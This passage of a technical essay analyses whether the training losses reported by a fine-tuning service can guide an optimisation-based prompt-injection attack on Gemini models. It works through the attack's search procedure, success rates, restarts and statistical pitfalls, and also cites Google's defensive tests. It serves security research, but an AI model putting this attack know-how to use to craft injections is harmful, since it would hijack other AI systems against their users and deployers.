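It follows from using the exact loss, unaltered, as a prediction of the training loss. The error on question $i$ is then $K(X_i)$, and the numerator is the sum of the squared errors. The denominator measures how much the exact losses vary between questions. Each exact loss is $l$ times an average, so the variance of the losses is $l^2$ times the variance of the averages. If $\text{Var}$ has its usual meaning, the denominator also needs a factor of $n$, the number of questions, but this doesn't change the behavior as $l$ grows.

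This formula measures how close the two scores are to being equal. The regression in their plot measures how well a straight line fits the scores, and the line's intercept absorbs the average value of $K$. If $K$ were 100 for every question and the exact losses had a standard deviation of 10, the regression would have an R-squared of 1, while the formula, with the factor of $n$ restored, would give −99.

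What lowers the regression's R-squared is variation in $K$. If $K$ and $L$ are uncorrelated across the questions, then

$$R^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(L)}{\text{Var}(L) + \text{Var}(K)}.$$

Both versions approach 1 for long answers, provided that the spread of the total logprobs keeps growing while the offsets stay the same. The factor of $l^2$ does not guarantee this growth, because averages over longer texts tend to move closer together, which shrinks the variance that $l^2$ multiplies.

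How fast the spread of the totals grows with length depends on why the answers differ. If some topics are persistently harder to predict than others, the spread grows in proportion to length. If the differences come only from independent random variation at each token, it grows with the square root of length. If the model becomes almost certain of every later token, as it might when reciting a well-known poem, the spread could stop growing. The next table compares the first two cases for offsets with a standard deviation of 10, again with invented figures.

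| Answer length in tokens | Spread of $L$, persistent differences | R-squared | Spread of $L$, luck only | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 3.2 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.99 | 31.6 | 0.91 |

The measured rise towards 1 therefore agrees with the conjecture. Labunets and colleagues say it validates their hypothesis, but that is too strong, because many other formulas would produce the same curve. A loss that counted every answer token at half weight would fit just as well, because a regression can have any slope. An offset that depended on the answer would also fit, provided it stayed small relative to the growing totals. The evidence for full weight and for an offset independent of the answer comes from the three plots, which show the gap itself.

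### From unrelated questions to neighbouring texts

Labunets and colleagues concluded that the training loss is an almost perfect proxy for the adversarial objective when the target string is long. The fit over ten questions does not support this conclusion, even if the conjecture is exactly right. The correlation depends on the ratio of two spreads, and both spreads change when the texts being compared are nearly identical.

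Write $\sigma_L$ and $\sigma_K$ for the standard deviations of the exact loss and the offset over some set of texts. If the two vary independently, the correlation between the training loss and the exact loss is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_L}{\sqrt{\sigma_L^2 + \sigma_K^2}}.$$

If the logprobs and the offsets both have a spread of 1, the correlation is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. If only the logprob spread increases, to 3, the correlation rises to 0.95. Ten essays on unrelated subjects might have a logprob spread of 100 and an offset spread of 10, which gives 0.995. A batch of one-token variants of a single question might have a logprob spread of 0.3 and an offset spread of 1, which gives 0.29. The formula for the training loss is the same in every case.

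How much $K$ varies within a batch depends on what $K$ includes. Hidden tokens at the start of every example would add the same amount to each candidate's loss and leave the ranking unchanged, but counting the input tokens could change it. Suppose two candidates add different tokens to the end of the Scooby Doo question, and the model gives one token a probability of one in a hundred and the other a probability of one in a million. If the loss counts the input at full weight, their offsets differ by 9.2. In the earlier example, the exact losses of the three candidates for that question differed by at most 0.12. The search would in effect choose the candidate with the most probable added token, regardless of its effect on the answer.

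If the weight were a hundredth as large, the offsets would differ by 0.09, about as much as the exact losses do. The exact loss would then meaningfully affect the choice, but the offset could still reverse it.

Labunets and colleagues' explanation of $K$ is therefore awkward for their conclusion, but they did not rely on the fit alone. In a separate ranking test on short answers, the candidate with the lowest training loss tended to be better than a randomly chosen one. In that test, $K$ either did not mask the exact loss or tended to rise and fall with it.

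Such a link between the offset and the exact loss would change how closely the training loss follows the exact loss. When the two have equal spreads, the training loss has a correlation of 0.71 with the exact loss if they are independent, 0.87 if their correlation with each other is 0.5, and 0.50 if it is −0.5. If the offset had a larger spread than the exact loss and a strong enough negative correlation with it, the training loss could rank candidates in roughly the reverse order.

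$K$ and $L$ could plausibly move together or in opposite directions. A stray token is improbable in context, which raises $K$, and may also make an obvious answer less likely, which raises $L$. But in a search for an answer the model would not otherwise give, the most effective tokens may be strange ones, which would lower $L$ and raise $K$. Testing on a question the model already answers correctly could therefore make the training loss look like a better guide than it would be in an attack.

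A better argument for long target strings than the one from the ten questions is that a longer answer has more tokens whose probabilities can change with the input, while the spread of $K$ between candidates doesn't depend on the answer. The exact loss should therefore affect the ranking more as the answer gets longer.

The benefit of a longer target string probably has a limit. A few sentences into an essay on exercise, the next word depends heavily on the essay so far, and changing one token in the prompt may hardly affect it. If such changes affect only the first sentence, adding a second page to the target string won't help. The ranking test used only short answers, so it doesn't show how far the benefit extends.

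### Whether anyone has repeated the comparison

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication on another service or on an open model. The reviewers who accepted the work by Labunets and colleagues for the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy noted that it covered a single service, and Labunets and colleagues replied by encouraging others to test more services. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the reported losses a "previously underexplored information leakage channel", but it credits this to Labunets and colleagues, so it adds no separate evidence.

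Labunets and colleagues ran simulations on an open model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, where they computed the exact loss and used it to guide the search. This let them study how the number of candidates affects the result. But the exact loss has no offset, so the simulations couldn't test whether a training loss with an offset would rank the candidates in a similar order.

Within months, the original experiment could no longer be repeated. According to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, the API had no model that customers could tune after Gemini 1.5 Flash-001 was retired in May 2025, although Vertex AI still offered tuning. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* explains how to get logprobs on Vertex AI too. If the same model supported both tuning and logprobs there, researchers could compare the two without assuming that two services ran the same model. They would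 still need losses for individual examples, and their results would apply to Vertex AI's training loss, which may not be the same loss that the Gemini API reported.

An open model would allow a cleaner test of the part of the argument still in doubt. A researcher could choose a known training loss, such as one that counts the input at full weight, and compute $K$ and $L$ separately for batches of one-token variants of harmless questions. How much $K$ and $L$ each vary, and how strongly they correlate, would show when such a loss can rank neighbouring texts, but not what Google's $K$ contained.

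## Choosing a better candidate and choosing the best one

The goal of using a surrogate to pick from a batch may be to find a candidate with a lower exact loss than one drawn at random, or to find the candidate with the lowest exact loss in the batch. A weak correlation between the surrogate and the exact loss is enough for the first goal. The second is very unlikely to be reached in a large batch unless the correlation is almost perfect.

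The gain measures how well a search chooses a better candidate. It is the average exact loss of the batch, which is the expected loss of a random pick, minus the exact loss of the chosen candidate. For choosing the best candidate, the natural measure is how often the search picks it. For example, if the exact losses are 0.290, 0.335 and 0.410, their average is 0.345. A search that picks the candidate at 0.335 gains 0.010 but misses the best candidate, which is at 0.290.

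### A test on three factual questions

Labunets and colleagues tested single choices of this kind on three questions with short, well-known answers: the breed of Scooby Doo, the first president of the United States, and the name of the spy with the codename 007. They made ten variants of a question by adding a random token to its end, using only tokens that left Gemini's answer unchanged. They then took the variant with the lowest training loss and checked where it ranked among the ten by logprob. They did this 100 times for each question, with fresh tokens each time.

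For all three questions, the chosen variant's ranks clustered near the top of the ten. With a useless score, it would have landed at each rank about 10 times in 100, give or take 3, for an average rank of 5.5. The chosen variant tended to beat a random one, though it was not always the best.

The main limit of this test is that the model already gave the target answer on every variant, whereas at the start of an attack the model would not give the target string. Labunets and colleagues could hardly have tested that case in the same way, because Vertex AI supplied logprobs only for responses that the model had generated.

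This limit could bias the result in either direction. When a model is nearly certain of an answer, the exact losses of all the variants are close to zero, so even a small variation in the offset could hide the differences between them. With an improbable target string, the exact losses can differ more, which should make the training loss a better guide. However, the possible link between effective tokens and a higher offset, described earlier, would make it a worse guide.

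If the training loss counts the input, the offset also depends on the new token's position. A token at the end adds only its own term, while replacing a token in the middle also changes how probable the later input tokens are. The offset could therefore vary more in a search that edits the middle of a text than it did in this test.

### The expected gain from one choice

To estimate how much a choice lowers the loss, we need a model of how the surrogate and the exact loss vary together, because ranks don't measure the size of a difference. The simplest model treats the two scores of a random candidate as jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. Let $\sigma_L$ be the standard deviation of the exact loss across candidates.

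Under joint normality, the average exact loss at a given surrogate score follows a straight line. Candidates that score $z$ standard deviations below the mean on the surrogate have exact losses that average $\rho z$ spreads below the mean. The search picks the lowest of $N$ surrogate scores. Let $e_N$ be the expected maximum of $N$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Since that distribution is symmetric, the lowest score is on average $e_N$ standard deviations below the mean, and the expected gain is

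$$G = \rho \, \sigma_L \, e_N.$$

There is no simple exact formula for $e_N$, but Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a close approximation:

$$e_N \approx (0.2069 \ln \ln N + 0.942)^4.$$

If candidates' true values are normally distributed, the best of 10 is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.50 above and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above. A searcher whose score has a correlation of 0.5 with the true value gets half of that gain, or 1.62 standard deviations from 1,000 candidates. More candidates can therefore make up for a mediocre score, but it takes many more, since a searcher with a perfect score would gain as much from about 12.

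The gain is proportional to the correlation but grows very slowly with the number of candidates. Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 1,000 roughly doubles the gain, as does increasing the correlation from 0.4 to 0.8. Selecting with a perfect score would give a gain of $\sigma_L e_N$, so a surrogate achieves a fraction $\rho$ of the possible gain, whatever the batch size.

Landesberg's study of a language model judge allows a rough check of the formula. For the study's within-prompt correlation of 0.27, the formula predicts a captured share of 27%, but Landesberg measured 21%. The judge's many ties may account for some of the shortfall, and the scores may not have been close to normally distributed.

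The formula gives the gain over a random candidate, not over the current text. Most random edits may well make the text worse, so whether the search makes progress can depend on the batch size. Suppose that the average edit raises the exact loss by one spread and that the correlation is 0.5. Choosing from 10 candidates recovers 0.77 spreads, so the chosen text is on average 0.23 spreads worse than the current one. Choosing from 1,000 recovers 1.62 spreads, so the text improves by 0.62 spreads on average.

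### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that candidates are independent draws, that the average exact loss is linear in the surrogate, and that the surrogate scores are normally distributed. The first assumption is reasonable when a search draws its edits at random from the same pool. The other two are approximations and are least reliable in the tails.

The exact loss can't fall below zero, but a normal distribution has no lower limit. The Scooby Doo question starts with a loss of 0.328, so no edit can lower it by more than that. If the spread were 0.2, the formula would predict that using a perfect score to choose from 1,000 candidates gives a loss 0.65 below the average candidate's, which is possible only if the average candidate is much worse than the starting text.

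Rare, large errors in the surrogate harm the search more. A correlation mostly describes ordinary candidates, but a search through 1,000 candidates picks one from the extreme end of the surrogate's range. Suppose the exact losses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the surrogate differs from the exact loss by the same offset for 99% of candidates. For the other 1%, chosen independently of the exact loss, the offset is 5 lower. The correlation between the surrogate and the exact loss is still 0.90.

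| Candidates | Gain predicted by the formula | Actual expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.38 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.90 | 1.5 |

With 10 candidates, the batch usually contains no misleading ones, and the formula is accurate. With 100, it often contains exactly one. The search almost always picks that candidate, which is no better on average than a random one, so the choice is worse than it was with 10. With 1,000, there are about ten misleading candidates, and the search in effect picks the best of those ten.

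These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible for a training loss that includes the loss on the input. A few edits may happen to make the input much more predictable, which lowers the offset without making the answer more likely.

Rare extremes can also help. If a few tokens greatly lower the exact loss and the offset has no such outliers, those tokens stand out on the surrogate too, and the gain can exceed the prediction. A researcher can't tell which case applies from one correlation for the whole batch. The direct test is to compute the exact loss of the candidates with the lowest surrogate scores, since a search would keep those.

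### Picking the single best

With only two candidates, the better one is the best one and the two tasks coincide. The difference between two candidates' surrogate scores and the difference between their exact losses are jointly normal, with the same correlation $\rho$ as the scores themselves. The surrogate puts the pair in the right order when the two differences have the same sign, which happens with probability

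$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

The formula has a geometric interpretation. Two normal variables with correlation $\rho$ behave like measurements of one random point along two directions separated by an angle whose cosine is $\rho$. The lines where each measurement is zero divide the plane into four wedges. The signs disagree in two of these, which together take up a share of the plane equal to the angle between the directions divided by 180 degrees. For a correlation of 0.5, the angle is 60 degrees, so the surrogate picks the better of two candidates with probability 0.67. A correlation of 0.9 raises this only to 0.86.

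As a batch grows, the chance of picking the best candidate falls while the gain rises. The next table shows both, assuming joint normality with a correlation of 0.5.

| Candidates | Gain with a perfect score | Gain with correlation 0.5 | Chance of picking the best with correlation 0.5 | Chance with a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.1 |
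| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.045 | 0.001 |

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* notes that, for any correlation below 1, the chance of picking the best candidate tends to zero as the batch grows. To be best on both scores in a batch of $N$, a candidate has to be roughly in the top $1/N$ of the distribution on each, and the overlap between these two groups shrinks as $N$ grows. With a correlation of 0.5, a candidate in the top tenth on the surrogate has a 32% chance of being in the top tenth on the exact loss. The chance falls to 13% for the top hundredth and 5% for the top thousandth.

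Having more candidates also makes the choice safer. With 10 candidates, the chosen one has about a 20% chance of being worse than the average of the distribution. With 1,000, that chance falls to about 3%, even though the search almost never finds the best of the 1,000.

The test on the three questions recorded the rank on one variable of the item that comes first on another. David, O'Connell and Yang (1977) worked out the theory of this quantity in *Distribution and Expected Value of the Rank of a Concomitant*. For 10 candidates and a correlation of 0.5, the normal model gives an average rank of about 3.3 and a 29% chance of choosing the best candidate. A moderate correlation would therefore produce ranks that cluster near the top but are not always first. Such ranks don't require the nearly perfect proxy that Labunets and colleagues inferred for long answers.

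### Aiming for good enough

Engineers faced the same problem when they had to choose among thousands of designs for factories or communication networks with only a rough simulation of each. In *ordinal optimisation*, they rank the designs instead of estimating their exact performance. Lau and Ho (1997), in *Universal Alignment Probabilities and Subset Selection for Ordinal Optimization*, describe its central idea as "goal softening". The designer looks for a good enough design, such as one in the top 5%, instead of the single best, and may also keep several designs instead of one.

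Softening the goal from the best candidate to a good one helps even with no information about which candidates are good. Lau and Ho show that if a designer picks 67 designs out of 1,000 blindly, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them is among the true top 67. As in the birthday paradox, there are many possible matches and only one has to occur. When scores are noisy, they write, the chance that the top-scoring design is truly the best is often too small to be useful, while the chance that the 50 top-scoring designs include at least one of the true top 50 can be close to 1.

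They also tried a deliberately crude surrogate. The true function was a rising line with 500 rapid oscillations on top, and the surrogate was the line alone. In each of 1,000 trials, they used the line to select a set from 1,000 random points and counted the good points in the set. The sets generally met their targets at least 95% of the time. This success depended on the line covering a wide range of values, because it matched the true function's overall trend but not its local variation.

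A greedy search keeps only one candidate per round, but it can aim for a good candidate instead of the best one, which can make success much more likely. In the normal model with a correlation of 0.5, the candidate chosen from 1,000 has a 4.5% chance of being the best but about a 49% chance of being in the true top 50.

A highly ranked candidate can still have a high loss. Lau and Ho point out that the top 1% of a space of 10¹⁰ designs still includes the one ranked 100 millionth, and that goal softening may not be satisfactory when good designs are extremely rare. If only one edit in a million makes the target string noticeably more likely, a candidate in the top 5% is probably useless.

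### The size of the mistake

Research on *multi-armed bandits*, in which a learner tries several options with random rewards, as a gambler might try slot machines, distinguishes the two tasks by how each penalizes errors. In *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) study a learner who must recommend one option after a fixed number of trials. They judge the recommendation by its simple regret, the regret defined earlier with average rewards in place of exact losses.

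One of their examples is a cosmetics company that tests several formulas for a cream before selling one. Poor formulas cost no more to test than good ones, so only the quality of the final product matters. In a medical trial on seriously ill patients, by contrast, every poor treatment does harm during the test. Scoring a batch of candidates is like testing the cream, because each candidate takes one query whether it is good or bad.

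Bubeck and colleagues contrast simple regret with *best-arm identification*, where the recommendation is either right or wrong. They note that such a test ignores near misses. Counting how often a surrogate picks the best candidate has the same drawback.

Near-ties are also what makes identification expensive. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) measures the difficulty of identifying the best option by

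$$H = \sum_{i \neq i^*} \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2},$$

where $i^*$ is the best option and $\Delta_i$ is the amount by which option $i$ falls short of it. A rival that falls short by 0.1 adds 100 to the sum, and one that falls short by 0.01 adds 10,000. A learner who only wants a small regret can ignore the second rival, since choosing it would cost almost nothing.

A larger gain can come with a larger regret. In the normal model with a correlation of 0.5, the regret is the gap between the two gain columns in the table, which is 0.77 spreads for 10 candidates and 1.62 for 1,000. The larger batch gives a better choice, but the regret also grows because the best candidate in the batch improves faster than the chosen one. The gain measures the search's progress, while the regret shows how much a better score could improve the choice.

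The bandit results only partly apply to surrogates, because they rely on repeated trials. *Ordinal Optimization Fundamentals* shows that with repeated simulation, the error in the order of the designs shrinks exponentially, while the error in their estimated values shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. Both results concern random noise that averages out, but repeating a query doesn't remove an offset that depends on the candidate, because the offset is the same each time. Labunets and colleagues got identical losses when they resubmitted the same examples to Gemini's service, so repeating the queries would not have improved the ranking.

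### Why the winner's score is too good

The candidate with the lowest surrogate score usually scored that low partly by luck. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this effect in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the recommended option is on average worth less than its estimate, because selection favours options whose values were overestimated.

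The proof takes two steps, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out for values and which work equally well for losses. Let $\hat{x}$ be the candidate with the lowest surrogate score and $x^*$ the one with the lowest exact loss, and suppose that the surrogate equals the exact loss on average. Then $L(\hat{x}) \ge L(x^*)$ and $S(\hat{x}) \le S(x^*)$, so

$$L(\hat{x}) - S(\hat{x}) \ge L(x^*) - S(x^*).$$

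The right-hand side is zero on average, because the choice of $x^*$ does not depend on the errors. The left-hand side, the amount by which the winner's exact loss exceeds its score, is therefore at least zero on average.

The effect can be large. Ben-Haim reproduces an example from Smith and Winkler in which all the options are equally good and the estimates have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best estimate is then too good by 0.85 on average with three options and by 1.54 with ten. These are the values of $e_N$ again, because the apparent advantage is entirely error.

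Real differences between the options weaken the effect, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), they traced the original figures to an error in their simulation. With three options whose true values are two standard deviations apart, the analyst picks the best one 92% of the time, but the winner's estimate is still too good by 0.21 on average, rather than the 0.05 originally reported.

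If a surrogate is the exact loss plus an independent, normally distributed offset, a fraction $\rho^2$ of the apparent gain is real, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the surrogate and the exact loss. With a correlation of 0.5, only a quarter of the winner's lead in score is a real reduction in the exact loss. If the exact losses have a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviations are 1.73 for the offsets and 2 for the surrogate scores. The best-scoring candidate of 1,000 then appears to beat the average by 6.48, but its exact loss is only 1.62 lower. A searcher who stopped once the score had fallen by a set amount would stop much too early.

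Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior expectation, which here means multiplying the winner's lead by $\rho^2$. If the errors are equally large for every candidate, the correction shrinks all the leads by the same factor, so the same candidate wins and only the searcher's expectations change. If some candidates have noisier scores than others, the correction shrinks their leads more and can change which candidate wins. Ben-Haim objects that the method needs probability distributions that the analyst may not have. A searcher without access to the exact loss has the same problem, because they cannot estimate $\rho$ from the surrogate alone.

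The same bias can affect a measured attack success rate. Labunets and colleagues ran 45 rounds on each test case, judged 20 responses to the text from each round, and reported the highest success rate. If every text had a true rate of 50%, the highest of the 45 estimates would average about 74%. The bias would be smaller for texts that nearly always or nearly never succeed, and judging the selected text again on fresh responses would remove it.

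## How noisy choices add up over a whole search

A search makes dozens of choices in a row, each starting from the text that the previous one selected. Whether the mistakes accumulate depends on whether the error in a text's score changes each time the text is scored or stays the same.

### Random error and fixed offset

Random error changes each time the searcher scores a candidate, and averaging n scores of the same candidate divides the error's standard deviation by √n. Suppose two candidates have exact losses of 0.290 and 0.335, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Comparing one score for each candidate puts them in the right order about 62% of the time, while comparing averages of a hundred scores each does so more than 99.9% of the time.

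Averaging does not remove a fixed offset, and Gemini's reported losses had an error of this kind, since identical submissions returned identical losses. Labunets and colleagues' procedure added another error. The service returned the losses in a shuffled order, and their reconstruction of the original order got about 7–8% of the positions wrong, though more than 90% of pairs stayed in the right order. As a result, the search sometimes read one candidate's loss as another's. Since each round brought new candidates, the mistakes affected different texts each time and acted much like random error.

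### What a fall in the surrogate guarantees

With a fixed offset $K$, the search descends $L + K$ instead of $L$. Let $x_0$ be the starting text, $x_T$ the text after $T$ rounds, and $D = S(x_0) - S(x_T)$ the total fall in the surrogate. Since $L = S - K$,

$$L(x_0) - L(x_T) = D - [K(x_0) - K(x_T)] \ge D - R,$$

where $R$ is the most by which any two offsets differ. If the surrogate falls from 40 to 12 and $R$ is 5, the exact loss falls by at least 23. It could fall by as much as 33, if the offset rises by 5 along the way.

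This result is the same for any number of rounds. If the surrogate never rises, the exact loss can rise in a round only if the offset falls by at least as much. The offset has a range of only $R$, so 45 rounds can produce a net rise in the exact loss of at most $R$, the same limit as for a single round. Once the offset is as low as it can go, any further fall in the surrogate has to come from the exact loss.

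Random errors have no such limit. Suppose all candidates are equally good and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. In each round, the best of ten new candidates scores on average 1.54 below a fresh reading of the current text. After 30 rounds, these apparent improvements add up to about 46, although the exact loss has not changed. An offset that changed between rounds, for example because the provider updated the model, could mislead a search in the same way.

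The guarantee is useful only if $R$ is small, and the searcher can observe $D$ but not $R$. Labunets and colleagues let their search change 40 tokens. If a training loss counted the input at full weight, and each token's log-probability could vary by 5, $R$ would be 200, and a fall of 28 would be too small for the guarantee to apply. The actual error may be much smaller, because it depends only on the offsets of the starting and final texts.

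The starting text can also bias the search. The starting text used against Gemini contained rows of identical punctuation marks, which are easy to predict after the first few. If Gemini's loss counted the input, most substitutions would have raised the offset, and the search would have accepted these only when they lowered the exact loss by more than they raised the offset. The exact loss would then have fallen further than the reported loss, but the search would also have rejected some useful changes.

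### Why guidance weakens late

Early in a search, the candidates may differ widely in exact loss, so a modest offset rarely changes the winner by much. These differences tend to shrink as the loss approaches zero, or as the search reaches a text that few single changes can improve, but the offsets may not shrink.

Suppose the offsets have a spread of 0.5 throughout the search and are independent of the exact losses. When the exact losses have a spread of 2, the surrogate's correlation with them is 0.97, and the one-step formula gives an expected gain of 6.3 from 1,000 candidates. When their spread has fallen by a factor of 20, to 0.1, the correlation is 0.20 and the expected gain has fallen by a factor of about 100, to 0.06.

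The search may eventually reach a text where no single change lowers the surrogate loss. By the bound for a single choice, no single change to this text can lower the exact loss by more than $R$. Some changes may still lower the exact loss by a smaller amount without lowering the surrogate loss.

The success rates that Labunets and colleagues recorded over time fit this account. Their attack on Gemini 1.0 Pro made most of its progress in the first 10 to 15 of 45 rounds. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, progress came mainly just after the start and each of two restarts. But a search guided by the exact loss might show the same pattern, because the easy improvements run out whichever score the search uses.

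### Keeping, restarting and checking

Labunets and colleagues included the current text in every batch and kept it if no new candidate scored lower. This rule keeps the surrogate from rising, so $D$ is never negative and the exact loss can end at most $R$ above its starting value, however long the search runs. A search without the rule has to accept an edit even when every available one is harmful.

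If the scores contain random error, the search should also rescore the current text in each round. The text with the best score in a batch usually got that score partly because the error happened to favor it. If the search kept using that score, later candidates would have to beat a score that was too good, and the search could stall.

A search that keeps its current text can get stuck on one with an unusually low offset, because that text scores better than neighbours with a lower exact loss. A restart returns the search to its starting text and draws new candidates. It doesn't change any text's offset, but the new path may avoid the trap. If each run independently had a 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three runs would succeed would be 78%. Labunets and colleagues divided their 45 rounds into three runs of 15, which helped against 1.5 Flash but not against 1.0 Pro.

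They also checked real outputs. From its 45 texts, the search returned the one with the highest judged success rate instead of the one with the lowest training loss, so the offset did not directly affect the final choice. It still affected which texts were available, because the judge's verdicts did not influence the path of the search.

### A theorem about guidance that is good half the time

A result from optimisation theory seems to cover this kind of unreliable guidance. Bandeira, Scheinberg and Vicente (2013) prove in *Convergence of trust-region methods based on probabilistic models* that a search can make lasting progress even if its local guidance is good only half the time.

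A trust-region method minimises a function of continuous variables. At each step, it builds a simple model of the function, often a quadratic, and uses it only within some radius of the current point. It finds a point within that radius where the model's value is low, then computes the function's true value there. If the true decrease is a large enough fraction of the predicted one, the method normally moves to the new point and enlarges the radius. Otherwise it stays at the current point and shrinks the radius.

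Bandeira and colleagues study a version in which the models are random. A model is good if, within a radius $\delta$, its gradient error is at most a constant times $\delta$ and its value error is at most a constant times $\delta^2$. Each model must be good with probability at least one half, whatever happened in earlier steps. The function's gradient then tends to zero with probability one.

The proof first shows that the radius tends to zero. Each time the method enlarges a radius that is already above a given size, the function falls by at least a fixed amount, and this can't happen forever because the function has a lower bound. If the gradient stayed away from zero, then once the radius was small enough, every good model would produce a successful step and enlarge it, while a bad model could at worst shrink it by the same factor. With good models at least as likely as bad ones, the radius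 would keep returning to a fixed level, which contradicts its tending to zero.

Two of the theorem's assumptions fail for a search guided by a training loss. The theorem requires a smooth function, with a gradient that does not change too abruptly, so that shrinking the radius makes a good model more accurate. But a search over texts cannot take a step smaller than one token. Smoothness can greatly reduce the number of evaluations a search needs. On a standard test function of two variables, a trust-region method with quadratic models needed 62 evaluations, while a random search needed 3,724 to reach a less accurate answer.

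The method also requires the function's exact value when it accepts a step, so a bad model can waste a step but can't make the function's value worse. A search guided by a reported loss uses the same surrogate to propose a change and to accept it, so it has no independent check. GCG can check changes against the exact loss, but its problem isn't smooth either.

The condition on probability is also doubtful, because a fixed offset gives the same wrong ranking every time the search reaches the same candidates, so the chance of good guidance there could be zero. The "half" in this condition is not the share of pairs that a score puts in the right order, since random scores would order half the pairs correctly. The exact loss has a lower bound, as the theorem requires. But even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be the global minimum.

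*A Trust Region Method for the Optimization of Noisy Functions* (Sun and Nocedal, 2022) allows any error in the values and gradients up to fixed bounds, including a fixed offset. Its method keeps returning to a region where the gradient is small, rather than settling at a point where it is zero. The size of that region depends on the error. If the gradients are exact, the smallest gradient at which the analysis guarantees progress grows with the square root of the error in the values.

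Sun and Nocedal also explain why the usual acceptance test can fail late in a search. As the steps get smaller, the predicted decrease shrinks, but the measured decrease can still contain the full error, so the ratio between them can fluctuate widely. They correct for this by adding a term proportional to the size of the error to both parts of the ratio. This requires a bound on the error, which a searcher using a reported loss does not have. They also assume a smooth function, so for texts their result supports the idea that guidance weakens only by analogy. *First- and Second-Order High Probability Complexity Bounds for Trust-Region Methods* (2022) also studies noisy values.

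### Replacing the losses with random numbers

No theorem establishes the benefit of a surrogate over a whole search, so it has to be measured. Labunets and colleagues reran their search with random numbers in place of the training losses and changed nothing else. They used 40 prompt injections from PurpleLlama, a security benchmark from Meta, and had GPT-4o judge the responses. The table gives the attack success rates.

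| Model | Unmodified injection | Random numbers | Training loss | Gain without the surrogate | Further gain with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% | 16.3 points | 21.5 points |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% | 18.8 points | 20.7 points |

The training loss clearly helped, but 40% to 50% of the total improvement came without it. The random version chose its edits at random and almost never kept the current text, since a random score would rank that text first only about once in 1,000 times. In effect, it produced a series of 45 random variations, and the judge's verdicts determined which one counted as the best.

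Random edits did not produce all of the gain seen without the surrogate. For 15 of the 40 examples, Labunets and colleagues added a short phrase to the starting text to introduce the injected instruction, and the unmodified injections apparently lacked this phrase. On 1.0 Pro, the random version's success rate hardly changed over the rounds, so much of its gain may have come from this phrase, or from surrounding the instruction with extra tokens, rather than from repeated attempts.

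Reporting the best round for each example inflates the scores of both versions, but not those of the unmodified injections, which had only one text per example. The inflation may differ between the two versions. If the random version produced more texts that succeed about half the time, where this bias is largest, the comparison would understate the value of the training loss.

The published margins of error, about 4 points for each search, come from scoring the same texts repeatedly, so they don't cover the choice of examples or random variation between searches. If each result came from a separate sample of 40 examples that either always or never succeeded, the difference between the two versions would have a standard error of 10 or 11 points. The measured differences are about twice that. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because both versions used the same examples. The differences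 were similar on the two models, which is some reassurance, but both models were also tested on the same examples.

The comparison shows that the training loss contained useful information, but it does not show how nearly the training loss matched the exact loss as a guide for the search. Measuring that would require a third search guided by the exact loss, and Gemini's interfaces did not provide the exact loss for arbitrary target strings.

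The surrogate usually helped less when Labunets and colleagues tried the finished texts on other versions of Gemini. With default settings, the guided texts from the attack on 1.0 Pro still beat the random ones by 21 to 23 points on two other versions of 1.0 Pro. In all the other transfer tests with default settings, from either attack, the lead was 0.5 to 11 points. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the guided texts from the attack on 1.0 Pro succeeded 86.5% of the time, the random ones 82.5%, and the unmodified injections 45.5%. Labunets and colleagues suggest that 2.0 Flash may have been better at following instructions, including injected ones.

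All of these models are now old. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of prompt injection to make it more resistant. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often such attacks would succeed today.

### Random edits and log-probabilities in Google's tests

Shi and colleagues also measured how much random edits can raise an injection's success rate without a surrogate. They took one injection aimed at Gemini 2.0, made random changes to its spelling and capitalisation, and kept the version that succeeded most often. Over 100 steps, the success rate rose from 8% to 44% on the 1,000 prompts they used to choose between versions, and from 4% to 32% on 500 other prompts. Those 500 prompts played no part in the choice, so lucky selection can't explain the 28-point gain on them.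 The gain is not directly comparable with those in the table, because this was a single injection with a low starting rate.

In another attack by Shi and colleagues, one language model proposed versions of an injection and another suggested improvements based on a score. The score was the average log-probability per token of the target string, minus the same average for a refusal. The researchers write that it "fails to guide the optimization effectively".

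The score could distinguish between candidates even when none of them succeeded, so the signal was not too sparse. But it did not reliably predict whether the model would produce the target string. Averaging could hide one very improbable token among many probable ones, and the score penalised harmless differences in spacing or quotation marks. Neither summing the log-probabilities nor concentrating on the least probable token helped.

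Shi and colleagues attacked a model using only its output text. A yes-or-no success signal was too sparse to guide the search, so they scored each response by its edit distance from the target, which is the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other.

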